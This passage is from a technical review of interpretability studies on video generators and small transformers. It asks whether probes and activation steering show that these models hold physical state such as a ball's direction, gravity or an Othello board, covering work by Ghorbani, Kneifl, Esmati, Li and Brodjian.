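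Linear readouts of the latent may be bound to fail on IntPhys because of how its clips are made. Ghorbani describes the impossible clips as spliced. If each of a scene's two impossible clips joins the beginning of one possible clip to the end of the other, the impossible pair contains the same beginnings and endings as the possible pair, so any weighted sum over the frames gives both pairs the same average score. This holds only approximately for the latent, because the autoencoder merges neighbouring frames, but it fits the scores of 50 to 54%. If this explanation is right, the chance accuracy results from the benchmark's design and is not evidence about the autoencoder.

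The same reasoning suggests that the absolute changes reveal only the change at the join, because changes within the beginnings and within the endings also cancel out. If a cube turns into a cone in full view, part of the picture changes abruptly at the join. If the switch happens behind a screen, both possible clips show the same screen at that moment, so joining them leaves no jump. If visible and hidden events were equally common, a readout that detected every visible event and performed at chance on the hidden ones would reach 75% pairwise accuracy, close to the 77.9% that Ghorbani measured.

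The readout therefore probably relies on sudden local changes, a low-level cue that requires no record of hidden objects. The cue is subtler than a flash at the join, since impossible clips change at most 3% more than possible ones on average, and picking the clip with the largest single change is right exactly 50% of the time. Other movements, such as a rising screen, presumably change the picture more. Scoring visible and hidden events separately would directly test whether the readout relies on local changes, but Ghorbani reports results only by type of violation. Pairwise accuracy was 79 to 82% for each type when the readout used both the grid features and their changes.

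This test contradicts Esmati and colleagues' claim that the latent lacks the signal, at least for Wan on IntPhys. It doesn't contradict their claim that the transformer makes plausibility easier to read. Their average of about 81% per video for Wan-1.3B is well above the latent's 62%, although that average also includes clips from InfLevel. Ghorbani grants that the transformer may well outperform the latent.

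Hidden events would be the best place to look for a larger contribution from the transformer. Esmati and colleagues stress that many IntPhys violations happen behind an object, where local motion does not reveal them. If linear probes on the activations succeeded when tested only on those clips, the network must have compared what went behind the object with what came out. Running the same clips through a transformer with random weights would be a useful control, because even an untrained network combines tokens nonlinearly and might make some of the signal readable.

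### Five checks for studies of video generators

Ghorbani ends with five checks for claims that a generator encodes knowledge its output lacks. The two main probing studies of video generators pass few of them.

| Check | Esmati and colleagues | Kneifl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Read the clean estimate as carefully as the activations, and measure what a layer adds | Not done | Not done |
| Score within a shared scene or prompt, and vary the amount of training data | Pairs within a scene, one amount of data | Empty prompt, one amount of data |
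| Try simple fixed transforms of the input | Linear probe only | Linear probe only |
| Find out what makes the target vary | Visible and hidden events mixed | Some correlations reported |
| Compare early stopping with a judgement of the decoded preview | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

The first check matters most for Kneifl and colleagues' finding that activations reveal a ball's motion while the latent is still 99% noise. The network predicts the clean video from that latent and the clean first frame, so its estimate may already show the ball rolling the right way. If so, tracking the ball in the decoded estimate would predict its motion about as well as the activations do, and the probe would have found no knowledge of the motion that the estimate lacks.

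Gravity is a good case for trying fixed transforms. Kneifl and colleagues averaged the latent over the tokens around the ball before probing it, which largely removes the ball's position. Software could instead locate the ball in each latent frame and fit a parabola to its path. That would probably recover gravity well from the clean latent, since each clip follows the ball for more than three seconds. If so, the large gap they found between activations and input would reflect what their linear probe could extract from each.

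The amount of training data can determine whether a layer probe or a number computed directly from the estimate scores higher. In Ghorbani's pilot study, with 64 prompts, the balance computed from the estimate scored 0.832 and the best layer scored 0.814. With about 200 training prompts, the layer scored higher. A probe with hundreds of inputs needs many more examples than a single precomputed number, which needs almost none. Kneifl and colleagues had 200 clips per scenario and IntPhys has 360, so their comparisons might also change with more data.

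A probe's score can mean different things depending on what makes its target vary. In MDM's ordinary motions, about four fifths of the frames with a gravity label came from bodies that hovered and barely fell, so a gravity probe mostly had to tell floating from falling, which is much easier than predicting a fall rate. Momentum raises a similar problem in Kneifl and colleagues' rolling clips. They drew each ball's radius and speed independently and made its mass grow with the cube of the radius. With the ranges they used, a weighted sum of mass and speed explains about 92% of the variance in momentum, although momentum is their product. Their probe on the tokens around the ball reached an R² of 0.93 in Wan 2.1 and 0.90 in CogVideoX-1.5, but it could score that well even if the networks didn't represent momentum.

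The fifth check applies to Tang and colleagues, who used a network trained on activations to discard unfinished videos. They compared it with random selection and other methods, but not with a judge that looks at the decoded preview. In the 50-step MDM, when a preview showed floating after a fifth of the steps, the finished motion floated 80% of the time, and this test needed no trained probe. Restarting those samples saved 3 to 7% of the computation. Even a perfect detector would have saved only 7 to 15%, because most motions don't float and a few prompts nearly always produce floating.

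### What ease of reading is worth

The data-processing argument doesn't show that later processing is useless. By the same argument, the visual cortex can't contain more information about a scene than the retina passes on, yet the cortex plainly does useful work. Hewitt and colleagues make this reply to researchers who took the inequality to show that probing is pointless. They argue that probes were never meant to estimate mutual information, and that making a property more accessible is an achievement in itself.

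How easily a quantity can be read may also affect whether the network can use it. Each block begins by multiplying the activations by fixed weights, so a later block can directly read any quantity that a weighted sum can recover. If recovering a quantity takes a more complicated calculation, some block has to perform that calculation first. Wan's transformer makes plausibility linearly readable, so the rest of the network could use it, but this doesn't show that it does.

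Results from skeletons may not carry over to video. MDM's estimate lists joint positions, velocities and foot contacts for every frame, so its physics is unusually easy to read. A video generator's estimate is a compressed picture, in which software must first find the object. Even with equally flexible readouts, a layer's advantage over the estimate might therefore be much larger in a video generator than in MDM. Ghorbani proposes repeating the experiment in a video generator by tracking a falling object in the finished video and comparing the layers with the decoded preview.

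The work is a single-author preprint, and Ghorbani didn't register the analysis in advance. He added the jump prompts, the tuned readouts and the second model after the first results. The code is public, but the researchers the preprint criticises don't seem to have published a reply yet. The argument about information and the result for Wan's latent are better supported than the finding of almost no hidden knowledge, which rests on two small families of models.

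Even with better data, the gain measure also couldn't show whether a network internally detects something that is already visible in its estimate. Suppose MDM had an internal detector that became active whenever a body floated. Floating is visible in the estimate, so the detector would add nothing to a good readout of the estimate, and the measured gain would be zero, just as it would be for a network without the detector. To tell the two networks apart, researchers would have to change the activations and see whether the motion changes.

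## What happens when internal states are changed

If a generator uses the activations from which a probe decodes a ball's direction, changing those activations should change where the ball goes. But almost any large change to the activations alters the video, so a convincing intervention changes only the intended property and does so more reliably than a different change of the same size. For example, a change meant to make a purple ball roll right instead of left should leave it purple and round, and a random change of the same size shouldn't reverse its direction. The edits to encoders and Jain and Wu's removal of position from Wan 2.2's activations didn't meet this standard, because neither tested where an object went in a generated video.

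### Turning a ball around

Kneifl and colleagues tried to reverse the direction of a rolling ball in the three generators they had probed. Their prompt described a purple ball that starts to roll on a wooden floor and leaves through the left or right edge. They used 52 random seeds for which the ball rolls left without intervention.

The researchers first trained a probe on the activations of all tokens, without averaging them, so its weights contain a separate vector for each token. While the model generated a video, they turned each token's activation part of the way towards its vector. The strength setting controls how far it turns. At 0.25, an activation at right angles to its vector turns by 22.5 degrees. They made this change at a single block during the first 10 of 40 steps, when the latent is mostly noise, then used software to track the ball in the finished video.

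| | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered block | 21 | 3 | 16 |
| Balls that roll right after a push to the right | 45% | 35% | 31% |
| Balls that roll right when the prompt names the right edge | 30% | 1.7% | 4% |
| Balls that roll right after a push to the left | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Balls that still clearly roll left after a push to the left | 77% | 50% | 33% |

Steering clearly beat the prompt in CogVideoX and Open-Sora. In Wan, the difference is only about eight of 52 balls, which could be chance. (One flip in 52 would be 1.9%, so the 1.7% must come from a different number of seeds.)

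The push to the left was the negative control. It never made a ball roll right, so the effect depends on the push's direction. But the last row shows considerable side effects. These balls were already rolling left, so the push should only have reinforced their motion, but in Open-Sora two thirds of them no longer clearly rolled left. Some moved vertically or ambiguously, and in other videos the tracking failed because the picture deteriorated or new objects appeared. A random push of the same size would be a useful further control, because a badly disturbed ball might roll right by accident.

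Kneifl and colleagues could not steer any other quantity. Their only good probes for speed and gravity used averaged activations, and adding a single averaged vector to every token failed to steer even direction. Weak changes had no effect, while stronger ones smeared the picture or moved all of it before the ball turned. They suspect that averaging caused this, because the ball occupies few tokens. In one comparison, the average kept only about 3% of the signal. Probes with a separate vector for each token need far more training clips than they had.

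Because the successful push needed separate vectors for each place and moment, it's also unclear what the push changed. In clips of a ball rolling right, the ball is on the right side of the picture in the late frames. The vectors can contain that pattern, so pushing towards them might move the ball along a rightward path without changing any variable for velocity. The experiment does show that activations in the noisy phase help determine the ball's path. To show that a velocity variable determines it, researchers would have to change only the ball's own tokens at one moment and find that its later path changes accordingly. Kneifl and colleagues note that this is hard to do during generation because the ball's position isn't known in advance.

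### Damaging one block at a time

Esmati and colleagues damaged blocks instead of steering them. They first used Wan-1.3B to regenerate 180 physically possible IntPhys scenes, starting from the noise that their backward runs had recovered. They then repeated each generation 30 times, each time adding random noise to the output of a different one of the model's 30 blocks at every step. The added noise made up about a fifth of the variance in the damaged activations.

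To score a damaged video, the researchers ran it backwards through the intact model and applied their plausibility probes. The surprise score is a probe's score for "impossible" minus its score for "possible", and a block's effect is the increase in the surprise score compared with the undamaged video.

In Wan, damaging blocks 0 to 8 had the largest effect, peaking around blocks 3 to 5, although plausibility is easiest to read near block 22. In CogVideoX-2B, the first few blocks also mattered most, while LTX-2B was sensitive to damage at both ends of the network. Esmati and colleagues infer that the network establishes physical structure early, but that this structure becomes easy to read only later.

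However, early damage may harm every aspect of the video, not only its physics. Noise added at block 3 passes through 26 more blocks, which all compute with the damaged activations, so colours and outlines should get worse too. This doesn't explain LTX's sensitivity near the output, but noise added there can reach the picture more directly because few blocks remain to remove it. To distinguish damage to physics from general damage, researchers could check whether corrupting a block lowers plausibility more than it lowers picture quality.

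When Wang and colleagues swapped activations between runs of the larger Wan 2.2, swaps in the early blocks seldom changed which object the model singled out. This makes it more likely that adding noise to those blocks does general damage. Noise shows that later processing needs a block's output to be intact, whereas a swap shows whether the block carries the particular information that differs between the runs. The early blocks may therefore be necessary for a good video without containing the decision about what happens in it.

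The scoring is also partly circular, because the probes that located the plausibility signal were also used to test whether damage had removed it. Esmati and colleagues trained these probes on intact clips and acknowledge that the measure may inherit their biases. A probe might label a blurred but physically correct video impossible because its training included nothing similar. Only half of the 360 public IntPhys clips are possible, so the 180 scenes must include many that the probes had trained on, and any departure from those clips could raise measured surprise. Human judges, or software that checks whether an object vanishes, would provide an independent score.

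### Attention that settles a path too early

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?*, changed smaller parts of Wan-1.3B. They mostly studied one prompt, in which a basketball falls onto a wooden floor and bounces. With some random seeds the ball bounced properly, but with others it bounced in mid-air, floated or froze.

In this model, video tokens take in information from the words of the prompt through cross-attention. Li and colleagues mapped how strongly each video token attended to the word "basketball". The map was random at the first of 50 steps. By the third, it showed several candidate positions in each frame, and by the fifth, it had nearly narrowed to one.

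They then set the output of selected attention heads to zero. They grouped the heads by how early each head's attention settled on the ball's final path, and by an estimate of how much each head contributed to the prompt's effect there.

| Heads switched off | Effect on the video |
|---|---|
| Attention doesn't follow the path (blocks 0 and 1 left intact) | Ball changes size a little, motion stays the same |
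| Attention follows the path, low contribution | Slightly different start, same path |
| Attention follows the path, high contribution | Path collapses |

The last group is smaller than the first, so its larger effect isn't due to the number of heads removed. The second row shows that a head's attention map can trace the ball's path perfectly even when the head isn't needed to produce that path, presumably because the head follows a position that other heads have already determined.

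Li and colleagues call this process motion planning. But the heads that matter carry information about the basketball to places in the picture, so switching them off may remove the model's ability to place the ball rather than a representation of how it moves. These may even be the same thing in this model, if it represents motion as a series of placements.

Self-attention, which connects the video tokens, has to make these placements consistent across frames. The model marks position with rotary position embedding, which rotates each token's query and key by an angle that grows with the token's coordinates. This tends to weaken attention with distance, so many heads attend to the same spot in every frame, even when the ball should have left it.

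In one failed video, the ball ended up stuck in the air. Candidate positions for the ball were scored by how strongly they and candidate positions in other frames attended to each other. In latent frame 14, a low position led at the second step, but a position higher up overtook it at the third, with a score of 0.33 against 0.21. Frame 10 had already settled on a position, with a score of 0.63, and that position favoured nearby ones in other frames.

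In Li and colleagues' account, whichever frames settle first influence the others, including frames earlier in the video, whereas a physics engine would compute frame 14 from the ball's state in an earlier frame. Their evidence for this influence is a sequence of attention scores. A direct test would be to take the ball position that settles early in frame 10, move it to a different height, and check whether the ball's position in frame 14 shifts accordingly.

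The repair scales down the vertical and horizontal coordinates during the first five steps. With a factor of 0.75, the model treats two tokens that are four positions apart as if they were three apart, so attention weakens more slowly with distance. On the 343 prompts of VideoPhy, the share of videos rated physically sensible rose from 29.4% to 39.9%. In a version fine-tuned on videos of physical events, it rose from 35.6% to 42.0%, but this gain of 22 videos could be due to chance.

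Even the larger gain doesn't confirm the mechanism. The researchers expected the repair to help most when solid objects make large movements. But without fine-tuning, scenes with only fluids improved by 7 percentage points, nearly as much as the 8 points for scenes of solids hitting solids. Rewriting the prompts without changing the model raised the overall share to 44.3%.

*Physics in 2-Steps* reaches almost the opposite conclusion about generators that start from an image. A blurry video made in very few steps can have better motion than the finished one, because later refinement overwrites that motion. In both accounts motion takes shape early, but they differ on when it goes wrong, and both could be right about different models. *The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models* (Diaz Chao, Preechakul and colleagues, 2026) found in tests with several balls that errors grow with the number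 of successive collisions even when the model gets more denoising steps, a pattern that neither account explains.

### Comparing a model with its simulator

None of these experiments had an exact answer to compare the changed video with. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained small models on data from simulators they could edit, which gave them that answer. They call a model editable if setting its internal state to match a changed simulator state produces the output that the change implies.

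One environment is the board game Othello, in which players place tokens to enclose their opponent's, which then change colour. A model learned to predict the next move from the moves so far. Because the training games consist of random legal moves, the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability. An edit changes the colour of one token on the simulator's board, which changes the legal moves.

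The other environment, Rayworld, is closer to video. Two discs move in straight lines at constant speed across a flat area and never collide. An observer casts 128 rays, and each ray returns the brightness of the first disc it hits (0.4 or 0.8), or 0 if it hits nothing, so a frame is a row of 128 pixels. The simulator's state consists of eight numbers, two for each disc's position and two for its velocity. An edit moves one disc to a new position and keeps its velocity.

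All the models are transformers with eight blocks and about 25 million parameters, and each predicts one step ahead. Their predictions are close to the best possible, so when an edit fails, poor prediction can't be the reason.

The researchers edited the models in three ways. Linear steering makes the smallest change to the activations that moves a linear probe's reading towards the target. Gradient steering moves the reading of a small neural network probe towards the target in many small steps. The inverse map is a separate network trained to produce activations from simulator state. Its output replaces all the activations at one depth for the current time step, and the remaining blocks then produce the prediction. None of the three methods is trained on the outputs an edit should produce.

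### One edit in numbers

Suppose a model has two activations and predicts frames of eight pixels. A probe computes the bright disc's position, in pixels, as 2 × the first activation − the second + 3. With activations of 0 and 0.5, it gives 2.5, which is correct because the disc covers pixels 2 and 3. The edit should move the disc to pixels 7 and 8, centered at 7.5.

The reading has to rise by 5. The smallest change that achieves this adds 2 to the first activation and subtracts 1 from the second, giving 2 and −0.5. The probe's reading is now 4 + 0.5 + 3 = 7.5. The change was chosen to produce this reading, so the reading reveals nothing about the model. The informative result is the frame that the rest of the network predicts from the new activations, which might look like this.

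| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct frame without the edit | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct frame with the edit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Model's frame after the edit | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The Edit Index uses only the pixels that should change, here 2, 3, 7 and 8. On these, the model's frame has a root-mean-square error of 0.2 from the edited frame and 0.6 from the unedited one, so

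Edit Index = (0.6 − 0.2) / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.5.

The index is 1 if the prediction matches the edited world and −1 if it still matches the old one. Edit Fidelity uses every pixel and compares the error with what it would have been without the edit. The model's frame has an error of 0.177 relative to the correct edited frame. If the model's original prediction was perfect for the unedited world, its error relative to that same frame was 0.566. Edit Fidelity is therefore 1 − 0.177/0.566, or 0.69. It would have been 0.75 if the edit hadn't also dimmed the other disc at pixel 5. Brodjian and colleagues count an edit as successful if its index is at least 0.4 and its fidelity is at least 0.25, so this one would pass.

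### Positions that probes can read but not move

The table gives the linear probe's score, where 1 is perfect, and the Edit Index for each method. Without an edit, the index is between −0.89 and −0.98.

| Environment | Linear probe | Linear steering | Gradient steering | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, standard rules | 0.975 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Othello, simpler placement | 0.947 | 0.35 | −0.06 | 0.66 |
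| Othello, simpler placement, no colour changes | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Othello, standard placement, no colour changes | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld, 128 rays | 0.872 | −0.10 | −0.16 | 0.59 |
| Rayworld, discs vanish for up to 12 frames | 0.907 | 0.02 | −0.09 | 0.51 |
| Rayworld, 5 rays | 0.850 | 0.14 | −0.10 | 0.81 |

The board that can be read most accurately from the model's internal states is also the hardest to change by editing them. If tokens never change colour under the standard placement rule, every game fills the same checkerboard in a different order, so a token's square determines its colour. This board can be read perfectly even from a network with random weights. Storing colour separately would not help the model, and its training games never show what a token of the wrong colour would do.

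Brodjian and colleagues conclude that each simplification of Othello's rules lowers editability. But in the variant with simpler placement and no colour changes, part of the failure was due to the editing method. An inverse map fitted only at the time step of the edit reached 0.86 on this variant, but it failed when it was the other player's turn.

In Rayworld, both kinds of steering failed even though probes read the discs' positions and velocities well. On the standard version, a neural network probe scored 0.973 on the trained model and 0.945 on an untrained one, so most of that readability didn't come from training. The version with vanishing discs is a better test of memory, because the model has to keep track of a disc's position while it's hidden. In that version, training raised the probe's score from 0.870 to 0.979, but steering still failed.

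Steering improved when the probe was trained to predict which of the observer's rays a disc covers, and how many, instead of the disc's coordinates. With 8 rays, the gradient steering score rose from −0.07 to 0.46. Dividing the area into a regular grid also helped, but less. The activations that control the next frame therefore seem closer to a description of the picture than to a list of positions.

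### What the inverse map writes

The inverse map's success shows that some set of activations makes the Rayworld model draw the disc in its new place, but not that the model normally stores positions and velocities. Feeding the activations at each depth straight into the output layer reveals a rough version of the next frame after three blocks and most of it after five. The inverse map starts to work well at about this depth. Brodjian and colleagues propose that the model shifts its recent frames along and then refines a rendering of the next one, and that the inverse map writes an approximation of this unfinished rendering.

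In the Othello model, by contrast, the inverse map works only after blocks 4 and 5. The prediction hardly gets worse if the last two blocks have no access to earlier moves, but it gets clearly worse if access is cut off from block 5 onwards. The model appears to assemble the board by the middle of the network and then compute the legal moves from it. For the board, this is close to the physics-engine hypothesis, in which the network builds a state and then uses it.

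Two controls help interpret the Rayworld result. Averaging the activations of the ten training examples closest to the target state gave an index of 0.33, versus 0.59 for the inverse map, so the map does more than reproduce similar training examples. But a small network trained to draw the frame directly from the simulator state, without the model, scored 0.61. The inverse map may therefore do much of the drawing itself, with the remaining blocks refining the result, so its success is weak evidence that the model can continue from a simulator state.

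The account of shifting and refining is plausible but remains a hypothesis. No experiment has isolated the operation that shifts the frames, and failed edits don't rule out a position variable that both types of probe missed. Brodjian and colleagues did try several alternatives, including steering along the directions in which the activations actually move when the state changes, but none worked.

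The edits also don't last in Rayworld. In one test, an inverse-map edit had an index of 0.61 on the frame it targeted and −0.63 one frame later. The model rereads the earlier frames at every step, and those still show the disc on its old path. The edit lasted only when the researchers rewrote the earlier frames to match.

### What prediction forces a model to keep

Brodjian and colleagues explain these differences with the causal state, an idea from a field called computational mechanics. It is the smallest summary of the past that still allows the best possible prediction. Two histories h and h′ belong to the same causal state if

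P(future | h, inputs) = P(future | h′, inputs) for all future inputs.

Inputs are set from outside, such as where the camera will point. A model can treat two such histories alike without predicting any worse. In the Othello version where the square determines the colour, a record of the occupied squares is enough, so the causal state contains less than the simulator's board. Under standard rules, the board is a complicated function of the moves and the next move depends on all of it, so computing the board helps a model predict that move.

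The researchers suspect that Rayworld's causal state also contains less information than the simulator's state. The theory explains this case less well, because steering also failed in a version where five observers around the area determine the positions of both discs almost exactly. In that version, histories with different positions lead to different frames, so the causal state should distinguish them. However, a causal state only determines which differences a model must keep, not how the model represents them. A transformer that can reread all the earlier frames may also never need to gather that information in one place.

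Brodjian and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the training. Each frame came from a different viewpoint, and the model had to form its internal state before receiving the next viewpoint, then draw the next frame from that state alone. With 8 rays, the index rose from 0.21 to 0.55 for linear steering and from −0.07 to 0.42 for gradient steering, so both became successful. With 128 rays, the values reached only 0.20 and 0.14. When the model could reread the whole history after receiving the viewpoint, steering failed completely.

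This is good evidence that training conditions affect whether a model forms an editable state, but the reported comparison can't separate two possible causes, the unknown viewpoint and the restriction to a single state. Training with the same restriction but a fixed viewpoint would show how much each contributes.

### From 25 million parameters to large generators

The 14-billion-parameter Wan 2.1 is 560 times as large as these models, but size may not be the main difference. Brodjian and colleagues argue that there is no reason for a larger Rayworld model to store positions differently, because the small one already predicts almost perfectly. Wan generates video by diffusion and learned from footage with many contacts, occlusions and moving cameras, whereas Rayworld's discs never touch. Brodjian and colleagues caution that diffusion models may behave differently.

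Rayworld shows that a model can predict almost perfectly and have positions that are easy to read from its internal states, yet offer no usable way to control those positions by changing the states. A good probe score alone is therefore not enough to conclude that Wan offers such control, though the Rayworld result doesn't predict whether it does.

The theory suggests that varied cameras alone may not push large generators towards a simulator-like state. Wan, for example, receives the prompt at the start, and its attention covers the whole clip at every step. Like the Rayworld model that could reread its history, it never has to fix a state before it has the information about what to draw. A generator that produces video step by step in response to a user's actions would have more need for such a state, especially if it couldn't reread everything it had already shown.

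Kneifl and colleagues' result fits either possibility. Their edit worked when it specified a change for every place and moment in the clip, but failed when it was a single vector for "rolling right". That resembles Rayworld, where edits worked best when they were defined in terms of the picture, but the single vector may also have failed only because it disturbed the background. Researchers could test the two explanations by editing one ball's speed inside a generator just before a collision and comparing both balls' later paths with a simulator's. The second ball's path would change correctly if the generator held a state like a physics engine's, but not if the edit merely redrew the first ball.
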